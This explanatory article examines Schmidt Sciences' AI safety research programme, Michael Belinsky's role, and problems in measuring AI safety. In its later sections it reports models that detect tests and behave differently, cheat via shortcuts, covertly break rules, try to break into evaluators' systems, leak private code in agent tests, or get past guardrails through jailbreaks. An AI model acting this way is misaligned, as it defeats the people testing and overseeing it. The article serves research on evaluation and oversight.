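# Michael Belinsky's Research Priorities for the Science of AI Safety

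## Who is Michael Belinsky, and where are his priorities written down?

Michael (Mike) Belinsky is a director in the AI institute of Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024 to fund scientific research. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences named him the lead of a new grant program called AI Safety Science, now the Science of Trustworthy AI. The program funds research into why advanced AI systems behave as they do and how to tell whether they are safe to use.

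Schmidt Sciences wants sound ways of measuring safety because it considers many of today's tests brittle and easy to train for. It wants foundational research on general principles that will outlast the current generation of products. It also wants university researchers to take a larger part, since the leading AI companies now do most of the safety research on the largest models. These priorities come from the program's web page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, which, like nearly every detailed statement of the program's aims, has no named author. Belinsky has said very little in public, so separating his priorities from his employer's takes some care.

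### From impact bonds to AI

Belinsky came to AI from philanthropy and public policy. According to his Schmidt Sciences staff biography, *Mike Belinsky*, he has a bachelor's in economics and government from Dartmouth College and a master's in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School. He was a principal at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy, where he led teams that advised foundations, impact investors and nonprofits on strategy. He also co-founded Instiglio, a social enterprise that develops results-based financing for low- and middle-income countries. There he led the team that designed India's first impact bond, for a primary education program called Educate Girls.

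In an impact bond, investors pay for a social program in advance. A separate funder, often a government or a foundation, promises to repay them with a return if an independent evaluator finds that the program met its targets. The arrangement depends heavily on measurement, because if the chosen indicator is a poor guide to what the children learned, the funder pays for the wrong thing. The AI program's interest in measurement may come from Belinsky's work on impact bonds, but he doesn't make that connection in either of his published remarks on AI safety.

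Before joining Schmidt Sciences, Belinsky worked at Schmidt Futures, an earlier philanthropic venture of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The Org, a business directory, lists him there as Director of Talent Ventures in one entry (*Mike Belinsky*) and gives his current title as "Director & Institute Lead" in another (*Michael Belinsky*). Schmidt Sciences' own staff list, *Team*, has him only as Director and Mark Greaves as Executive Director for AI and advanced computing, so "Director" is the safer title. His biography describes his job as supporting the institute's strategy and management and the design of its AI programs.

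### The documents and their vocabulary

The written record starts with Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), an unsigned, five-page draft research agenda dated September 2024. A research agenda like this lists the questions a funder would like scientists to answer, and applicants use it to judge which proposals might be funded. Schmidt Sciences said it expected to revise the text regularly as AI and the field developed.

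The 2024 agenda is mostly about large language models, or LLMs. An LLM is a computer program that learns patterns from an enormous amount of text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one. Eric Schmidt wrote in a Wall Street Journal essay that many LLMs cost more than $100 million to develop, as quoted in Adams (2025), *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. Nobody writes an LLM's behavior line by line, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it will do.

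An evaluation is any test meant to show what an AI system can do or tends to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. For example, three hundred exam questions with an answer key are a benchmark. If researchers give a model access to a mock office for an afternoon and watch whether it opens mail it shouldn't read, that is an evaluation, but it becomes a benchmark only once someone fixes the tasks and scoring so that others can repeat it. Schmidt Sciences said in the 2024 agenda that the scientific basis for benchmarks was rarely clear. It also acknowledged that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term, and loosely described the field as the study of AI behavior that might cause harm and of ways to prevent it.

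The second document is a press release of 11 February 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). It announced the program's first 27 projects, funded with $10 million. The recipients included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing inflated claims about AI. It is the only program document that quotes Belinsky.

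A month later, on 13 March, Schmidt Sciences opened *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), a request for proposals from researchers seeking funding. Applicants had until 30 April to submit an idea of up to 500 words. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, for example on written reasoning steps. Developers had long improved their models chiefly by making them larger and training them on more data. By early 2025 they had found that a model also did much better if it worked through a problem at length before answering, and Schmidt Sciences expected this to bring both new kinds of failure and new safeguards.

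The examples in the call were frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time, usually built by large companies. In spring 2025 these included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The 2024 agenda still mattered, because fit with its basic-research category was one of the criteria for choosing among full proposals. Schmidt Sciences now lists twenty projects on inference-time compute on its program page.

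In February 2026 the program, under its new name, published a full research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*. It is several times as long as the 2024 draft and likewise has no named author. A request for proposals accompanied it, and a job-board listing, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, gives the deadline as 17 May. Schmidt Sciences posted both the call and the agenda on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got a separate pilot program with its own call, listed on the same job board as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

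Much of the 2026 agenda relies on two more terms. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. For example, a customer-service model may pass every test on polite one-line questions, but those results are weak evidence of how it will respond to a customer who argues with it for an hour.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system reliably steers toward and what its developers or users intend. Schmidt Sciences defines a system's "goal" by its behavior, as whatever the system steers toward across many situations, especially under pressure. The steering could come from something like a stable plan inside the model, or only from rules of thumb and shallow pattern-matching. Finding out which is one of the questions the program wants to fund. Other groups use these terms a little differently. *The Singapore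 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as making AI meet intended behavior, goals and values, and adds that its definitions describe only its own use of the words.

Schmidt Sciences distinguishes two sources of misalignment. In misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, they might use user approval as a stand-in for helpfulness and end up with a system that flatters people. In underspecification, several different behaviors satisfy the stated objective equally well during training. One model might learn to report its mistakes, while another learns to report them only when somebody is checking. As long as somebody always checks, the two get identical scores. They behave differently only when conditions change, which is why the agenda so often discusses distribution shift and misalignment together.

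The latest document, from June 2026, is a joint request for proposals, Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which closed on 8 August. It concerns AI agents, which plan and act over many steps with little or no human oversight, and especially how large numbers of agents belonging to different owners interact. Schmidt Sciences handled the operations. Its partners were the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, with support from Google.org. The partners credit three papers as inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, but none from Schmidt Sciences, so the call is weaker evidence of what Schmidt Sciences would ask for by itself. Still, its program page now has a research agenda on multi-agent safety next to the general one, so the subject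 has become part of the program.

### Who speaks for the agenda?

In the February 2025 press release, Belinsky called the science of AI safety "a crucial new field" and said that philanthropists, AI companies and government all spend too little on it. He added that Schmidt Sciences was proud to support researchers who work to make AI safe and aligned with human values. Adams repeated the statement in a University of Illinois news item the following month.

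Belinsky's other remark was about which systems to study. He wanted the program to work on "problems that are of the current systems that people use today". The quotation appears to come from Alexandra Tremayne-Pengelly's Observer article of 18 February 2025, "Eric Schmidt's $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety", but the wording here is from a rewritten version, COINTURK FINANCE's *Eric Schmidt Funds $10 Million A.I. Safety Research Initiative*, which is a poor substitute for the original. That version also contrasts modern systems with outdated ones such as OpenAI's GPT-2, but the comparison is not in quotation marks and may be the journalist's own. Belinsky's remark is consistent with the published 2024 agenda, in which the institution had already promised to focus on state-of-the-art LLMs.

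Neither remark mentions how to measure safety, what misalignment is or the role of universities. There is no known recorded talk, panel or signed essay by Belinsky on the subject.

Singapore Conference on AI's *Michael BELINSKY* (2025) lists him as a participant in a meeting on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed what AI safety research should come first. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, lists him among its individual contributors, but this is thin evidence of his views. Song and colleagues explain that an eight-person planning committee prepared a draft, which then went through several rounds of comments from participants, but they do not record who proposed or objected to what. They also note that contributors took part in their individual capacities, so the document does not commit Schmidt Sciences to anything. The second edition, *The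 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), followed a new meeting in May 2026 and does not list Belinsky as a contributor.

Other people have spoken for the program or run parts of it. Stu Feldman, the chief scientist and president of Schmidt Sciences, described it in the February 2025 press release as "a movement to energize the scientific community into action". Ryan Gajarawala, an associate, was the contact for the call on inference-time compute and announced it on LessWrong in *Schmidt Sciences Technical AI Safety RFP on Inference-Time Compute* (Gajarawala, 2025). His staff biography, Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala*, lists supporting the Science of Trustworthy AI among his duties. The institute's visiting AI scientists include Peter Hase and Olawale Salaudeen. The staff list does not show whether either of them worked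 on the agenda, although Schmidt Sciences cites a 2025 paper by Salaudeen and colleagues in its questions about evaluation.

Schmidt Sciences' staff biography *James Fox* states that Fox leads the AI Safety Science program, the role that the press release gave to Belinsky. Fox has an Oxford doctorate in computer science, with research on technical AI safety, and was research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center, before he joined Schmidt Sciences. The biography is undated and uses the program's old name. Fox may have taken over from Belinsky after February 2025, or the two may have shared the work, with Belinsky responsible for the program as a director and Fox running it day to day. Belinsky's own biography does not mention the program.

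The 2026 agenda credits only unnamed "experts in academia, industry, and nonprofits". Belinsky's job includes designing AI programs, so he probably contributed to both agendas. There is no public record of which questions he proposed or whether he would defend all of them.

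## Why fund foundational research outside the AI companies?

Belinsky has said that philanthropy, AI companies and governments all underfund the science of AI safety, but he has not publicly explained why. Schmidt Sciences gives an economic explanation on the program's unsigned web page. The leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but they often have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety science than for more capable models and better products, especially when the benefits go to many people or take a long time to arrive. University researchers could do more of this work, but Schmidt Sciences said when it announced its first grants that they lack the resources to contribute effectively. On this argument, a philanthropy should pay for the work.

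### Safety science as a public good

Schmidt Sciences calls basic advances in trustworthy AI a "global public good". Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a university team works out why a common safety test stops working once developers train models to pass it, and publishes the answer. OpenAI and Google can both use the finding without paying.

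Suppose the research costs $5 million and would save each of five companies $2 million. To the industry, it is worth twice what it costs, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $3 million, so each company does better to wait for another to pay. Economists call this free riding, and it is a standard reason for governments and charities to fund basic research.

This reasoning applies only to published research. A company that finds a better way to test its models can keep the method to itself, in which case the method is not a public good. That strengthens the case for funding universities, where careers depend on publishing.

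The claim about incentives is harder to judge. Companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, which would be odd if they had little reason to study safety. They do so partly because nobody else has full access to those models. But they also have commercial reasons to care about safety, since few businesses will let an agent that ignores instructions handle their email.

Schmidt Sciences claims only that these incentives are often weaker than the incentives to improve products, which is very likely true. Generative AI firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), and their investors expect a return. But a company could spend far more on products than on safety and still spend enough on safety. So the argument works only if companies also neglect particular kinds of useful research. Schmidt Sciences gives no evidence for this on its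 program page, though it is plausible for work that would help competitors just as much, or that would become useful only after several generations of models.

Governments or companies could also fund this research instead of a philanthropy. Governments usually fund public goods because they can tax the people who benefit. Here many of the beneficiaries live abroad, so each government, like each company, is tempted to wait for others to pay. Companies can also pool their money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this through the AI Safety Fund, to which Schmidt Sciences also contributed. The best case for philanthropy is probably that a foundation can act without waiting for a legislature or competitors.

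### What counts as foundational?

Schmidt Sciences uses "basic" or "foundational" research to mean the study of principles that explain how AI systems behave in general. In the 2024 agenda, it hoped to learn how a model's data, training and later adjustments together determine what the model does. New models were quickly outgrowing the existing benchmarks, but tests based on such principles might stay useful as the technology changed. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences complained that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science", because developers add data and computing power and hope that good properties will emerge.

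The program's exclusions help clarify what counts as foundational research. In 2024, Schmidt Sciences excluded manual and automated red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a model to find its faults, as "good and important engineering advances" rather than basic science. The 2026 exclusions include near-term product engineering. Schmidt Sciences also excluded searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, unless the work contributes to a basic science of robustness.

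Zico Kolter's 2023 research showed how to get around the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Finding such attacks is red-teaming, while his Schmidt Sciences grant supports foundational research into why an attack developed for one model also works on others. A company can often patch its product against a particular attack, but an explanation of why models from different companies share a weakness could also help with future models.

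The program has not kept strictly to basic science. One project on Schmidt Sciences' list, "Adaptive Stress Testing for Automated Unsupervised Large Language Model Testing and Failure Classification", sounds close to the automated red-teaming that the 2024 agenda excluded. That agenda also included an applied category for testing abilities that matter in fields such as education and healthcare. Schmidt Sciences expected this work to turn up new problems for the theorists. In its 2025 call on inference-time compute, Schmidt Sciences asked for "swiftly conducted novel research" with concrete results, such as tools. That request fits poorly with the economic argument, which is strongest for slow research with no obvious product.

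Belinsky wants to study the systems people use today. This research can produce results that outlast those systems, because researchers can study a current model to learn about models in general. For example, developers still have their models reason at length before answering, so a good result about that kind of reasoning from a 2025 project could still apply to newer models.

The two aims conflict when a finding depends on the quirks of one model, which is hard to tell in advance. In 2024, Schmidt Sciences posed the research question of how far conclusions about current models would carry over to future ones. If they don't carry over very far, the program will have to choose between the two aims. Belinsky has not said publicly which he would choose.

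### Grants, computing and access

The program's grants have become larger and longer:

| | 2025 call | 2026 call, Tier 1 | 2026 call, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of grant | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million | $1 million to $5 million or more |
| Length | 12 to 18 months | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Limit on overheads | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Computing | Through the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | Funding, or use of Schmidt Sciences' own resources | Same as Tier 1 |
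| Access to company models | OpenAI credits | Credits with frontier model providers | Same as Tier 1 |

The 27 projects in the first round shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. For 2026, Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 proposals, and within that tier it gave priority to projects that were a main focus for the lead researcher. It also preferred collaborations among several laboratories and offered help from professional software engineers. These terms suit foundational research better than those of 2025. Even so, grantees can't build their own large models, though they can study existing ones, because many LLMs cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Eric Schmidt, which is over twenty times a $5 million grant.

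Overheads are the building and administration costs that a university charges to a grant. US universities often charge federal agencies more than 50% on top of a project's direct costs, so the 10% limit leaves more of the grant for research. But the university has to pay the remaining overheads itself, which is easier for richer universities.

The credits pay for use of an API, which lets a researcher's software send requests to a model on the company's computers and receive answers. The program also brings grantees together once a year. In the 2025 call, Schmidt Sciences said that these meetings typically put grantees in touch with other funders and with safety researchers at the leading companies.

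Schmidt Sciences (2025) also announced in July that it would join the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, alongside Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI Safety Institute and others. The partners planned to spend up to $20 million, with grants of up to $1.3 million each plus computing. They also hoped to attract venture capital for companies that make safety tools, so the project goes beyond the basic science in Schmidt Sciences' own program.

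Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on its 2026 call by that summer, but there is no public list of winners. In mid-November, its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, had news of 2026 awards in climate research, the humanities and other fields, but none for the Science of Trustworthy AI. The program may have made grants without announcing them. News of one award from the 2025 round, $300,000 to Aylin Caliskan for work on motivated reasoning in LLMs, came only in April 2026, in Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), almost a year after the first-stage deadline.

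### Can grantees be independent of the companies?

Researchers outside the companies are useful partly because they can report bad news, yet the program relies on the companies. OpenAI supplied the credits in 2025, Google DeepMind was a partner in the 2026 multi-agent fund, and Anthropic is a partner in the Alignment Project. Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, holds a grant, and advises the Alignment Project. There is no evidence that a company has interfered with a grantee's findings. A more likely problem is that researchers avoid questions that might make them lose their access.

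Schmidt Sciences could reply that researchers with no ties to the companies would find it much harder to study the models people use. Its own staff and outside reviewers assess proposals under the 2026 call. It also now offers credits with more than one provider, so grantees depend less on OpenAI. The first group of grantees also included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI. Kolter's research on ChatGPT's guardrails is weaker evidence of independence, because he published it before he joined OpenAI's board.

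This is a reasonable defense of working with companies, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Clear rules would help, such as one that stops a provider from withdrawing credits because it dislikes a result. Schmidt Sciences did not set out such a rule in either call.

### How much can outsiders see?

With API credits, an outside researcher can query a model but can't inspect its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, or see its training data. The researcher also can't read the company's internal reports of what went wrong.

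Those reports can change a reviewer's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Anthropic gave the three reviewers, who work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, its internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and that a university team with API credits would not have seen. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

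Better access can come with limits on what researchers may publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted parts of it, although it did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, drew on much more confidential data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, but the research is only partly a public good because other researchers can't check most of that evidence.

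Outside researchers can do much basic science without company secrets. Some developers publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, and grantees with enough computing power can study the internals of those models. Kolter's project is a good example, because a theory of why attacks transfer could let researchers study a weakness in an open model and predict it in a closed one. But some findings about open models may not apply to closed ones.

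 A company's monitoring, for instance, is something outsiders can only assess with the company's help.

### Can grants keep up with the technology?

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold during a one-year grant and 32-fold in 18 months. When Schmidt Sciences opened its call on inference-time compute in March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

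The growth rate of time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which still implies growth of roughly eight to thirteen times a year. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

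A study of one model's faults can be out of date before it is published. This is a good argument against narrow projects, and Schmidt Sciences makes much the same argument when it asks for results that won't soon become obsolete. It is a weaker argument against research into general principles, if grantees can find principles that hold for much more capable models. The projects on inference-time compute are too recent to show whether grantees can do this.

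Faster AI might also make the grants unnecessary, if models could soon do the research themselves. So far they are much better at tasks with checkable answers than at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Designing good evaluations is a large part of what Schmidt Sciences wants to fund, so people are still needed for now. But models are improving quickly, and that may change before a three-year grant ends.

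### Is the field still underfunded?

Belinsky made his remark about underfunding in February 2025, and philanthropic funding has grown a great deal since. Estimates for the main donors in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and close to $1.8 billion expected in 2026, although many are guesses and some money appears twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Schmidt Sciences gave $10 million in 2025, and the digest estimates it will give about $20 million in 2026, around 1% of the total.

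These totals cover far more than basic research at universities, including policy work. Other foundations do fund academic work close to Schmidt Sciences' interests. For example, the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team to study how well AI benchmark scores track real abilities in biology laboratories, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

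Public money is harder to add up. The Alignment Project's $20 million is small compared with the philanthropic total, and it combines money from governments, companies and charities. Company spending is even harder to add up because safety research inside a company overlaps with ordinary product development. The OpenAI Foundation's giving is hard to classify as company or charitable money because the foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists the foundation as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025 and an expected $250 million in 2026.

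Belinsky's claim is therefore harder to defend for AI safety as a whole than in early 2025. It is still plausible for foundational research at universities, which gets an unknown but probably modest share of the new money. Philanthropic spending on safety in all of 2026 is less than 1% of what generative AI firms raised in six months. That comparison shows how small the field is, but not how much money it could use well. The number of strong proposals that Schmidt Sciences rejects for lack of funds would be a better measure of that.

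## What would count as a sound measurement of AI safety?

Schmidt Sciences complained that benchmarks rarely have a clear scientific basis and soon go out of date. It also said in the 2024 agenda that people set the thresholds for worrying scores "only by intuition". These are the institution's views, not statements by Belinsky. Others share the general complaint, including Osborne and Barez (2026), who call in *Flying blind into the AI age* for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

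Schmidt Sciences sorted its research questions into three groups. The first, assurance, is about how much confidence a test can justify. The second, generalizability, is about whether a result for one model also holds for larger or later ones. The third is about automated testing, because Schmidt Sciences believes people can't adequately test such large and fast-changing AI systems by hand.

### How much confidence can a test justify?

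Researchers can guarantee a few simple properties of AI systems, for example that tiny changes to a picture won't change how a program labels it. According to the 2024 agenda, they can't yet guarantee complex safety properties, so developers have to rely on tests. Statistics can help developers work out how much confidence to place in a good result.

Suppose a model passes all 3,000 tests it is given. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. A higher failure rate would produce a perfect result less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing three by the number of tests approximates this bound.

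If the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 0.1% and people use it a million times a day, it could fail up to 1,000 times daily. Lowering that bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. Schmidt Sciences lists a project called "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Five nines means 99.999% reliability, which would take about 300,000 tests without a failure to show in this way. In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences asks for better ways to estimate the probability of failures so rare that they may never appear in testing.

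The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) has 356 tasks, made from 80 handwritten ones by using OpenAI's GPT-4o to vary the details. If a model passed all 356 and the tasks were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 0.8%. If the versions of each task always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 80 tests, and the bound would be almost 4%.

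The tests also have to represent real use. Suppose all 3,000 tests are short, polite questions, but 1% of real conversations are long arguments, in which the model fails one time in five. Those arguments alone would cause 2,000 failures a day, twice the supposed maximum.

If the model behaves differently when tested, the bound applies only to its behavior in tests, and running more tests doesn't help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that neither of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. UK AISI called this encouraging but couldn't conclude that the models would never do so in real use. It had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and the models might have behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

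Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, can also make a good score misleading. Zhang and colleagues (2024), whom Schmidt Sciences cites, wrote new questions to match a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, though the best models of the time did about equally well on both. Contamination is harder to define when the training data contain similar questions instead of identical ones, since models are supposed to learn from similar questions. Schmidt Sciences funds a project on this problem.

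More recent models can also try to cheat during the test. UK AISI accidentally made one test of hacking ability impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which new test questions would not have prevented. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

### Do results carry over to other models?

In 2024, Schmidt Sciences asked how far results would carry over to future models and whether conclusions about small or open models also apply to the largest ones. One hope is to find scaling laws for safety, formulas that predict how a property changes as models get larger or use more computing power.

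Results don't always carry over even between successive versions of one product. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 51% of the tasks in which it reached a dangerous situation, and its successor, Sonnet 4, in 49%. Despite similar overall rates, Sonnet 4 was much safer than Sonnet 3.7 when the user meant no harm and less safe when the user was malicious. Someone who had tested only Sonnet 3.7 could have predicted Sonnet 4's overall rate and still misjudged the situations in which it was likely to act unsafely.

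A finding can also go out of date within days. In November 2026, peralice, a writer on LessWrong, reported that models often kept cheating in tests even when it was obvious they were being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 a few days later. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the new model cheated 34% of the time on a task with a tempting shortcut, but only 7% of the time when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two models is large.

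Schmidt Sciences also asked whether comparing models with each other is useful. Some benchmarks measure how often one model beats another, or give each model a rating like a chess player's. When a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's, that gives one bit of information about two complicated systems. The preference may help a customer choose between them, but both models could still be dangerous.

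### Can models grade other models?

An automated test needs an environment where an agent can do almost anything without causing real harm, and a way to score what it does. OpenAgentSafety has both. Its developers acknowledge support from Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program and from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

In OpenAgentSafety, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested seven models as agents, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. The agents used a real web browser, files and software tools inside a sealed-off computer system, and exchanged messages with simulated colleagues and customers. In one task, a fired employee asked the agent to make a company's private code public, and several models did so. At the end of each task, a script checked for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also judged whether the agent's reasoning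 and actions were safe.

The GPT-4.1 judge rated the models' behavior unsafe in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which they reached a dangerous situation. To check the judge, two experts labeled 100 randomly chosen GPT-4o runs, agreeing with each other 94% of the time. They found unsafe behavior in 72% of the runs, but GPT-4.1 found it in only 36%. It often missed cases in which an agent carried out an unsafe request without saying that it would. A smaller model trained to judge agents disagreed with the experts on 26% of the runs, compared with 39% for GPT-4.1.

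Newer models may be better judges, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to today's tests. But the kind of error still matters, because training a model to get good marks from a judge like this could reward unsafe actions that the model doesn't mention. In the 2024 agenda, Schmidt Sciences asked how to make automated judges robust to this kind of optimization pressure. The script is a useful second check, since it sometimes found damage in runs that GPT-4.1 had rated safe. But it can't detect failed attempts, so neither method is enough by itself.

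### Three demands on an evaluation

In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences says an evaluation should have construct validity and predictive validity, and should stay informative under optimization pressure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. In OpenAgentSafety, agents often got stuck before they reached the dangerous part of a task, for instance because they couldn't log in to a website. The script that checks for damage finds none in these runs, so it marks them safe. The GPT-4.1 judge classified 45% of GPT-4o's runs as stuck in this way. In the rest, the script found damage 33% of the time. Counting every run would have lowered that figure to about 18% because GPT-4o was bad at using websites. A more capable successor that got stuck less often could then look more dangerous even if it were no less careful. Vijayvargiya and colleagues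 avoided this problem by leaving these runs out of their unsafe rates.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result forecasts behavior in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. But telling it the test's correct purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose substantially worsened them.

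These tests made the models look less safe than they were. That is better than making them look safer than they were, but it could still lead a developer to waste effort on problems that rarely happen in practice, or to choose the wrong model. Outside researchers would find it hard to repeat the comparison because it requires a company's records of real use.

Optimization pressure is a problem because developers can improve a test score without improving the property the test is meant to measure. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After the training, the rate at which the models' written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Covert actions rose from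 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed these mentions from the reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they added them.

The training may therefore have improved the scores partly by making the models better at spotting tests. The models rarely mentioned tests even after training, so this probably explains only a small part of the improvement, unless they often recognized a test without mentioning it.

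Schmidt Sciences expects applicants to deal with these problems in advance. According to its 2026 call, one common reason proposals fail is that they suggest a benchmark or other evaluation "without a credible validity argument". An applicant who proposes a set of difficult questions about deception, for example, has to explain why a low score would mean that a model is deceptive, and why that would still be true after developers start training for the test. This requirement is sensible, though a persuasive argument in a proposal doesn't guarantee that the finished test will be valid.

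### What if the model knows it is being tested?

People sometimes behave differently when they know researchers are watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, studied something similar in AI models. They looked for patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it works) that accompany awareness of being tested, then strengthened or weakened those patterns to see how the model's behavior changed. Test awareness significantly affected safety, and the effect differed from model to model.

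This method is more direct than asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested, but it requires access to the model's internals, so the two researchers used open models. Schmidt Sciences cites the paper in the 2026 agenda, where it asks how measurement can remain informative when models react to being tested. It also funds a project called "Investigating Hawthorne Effects in Large Reasoning Models".

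AI models are now very often aware of tests. The latest evidence is in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show how far the test results were wrong.

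Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring that. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that the company used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model's awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

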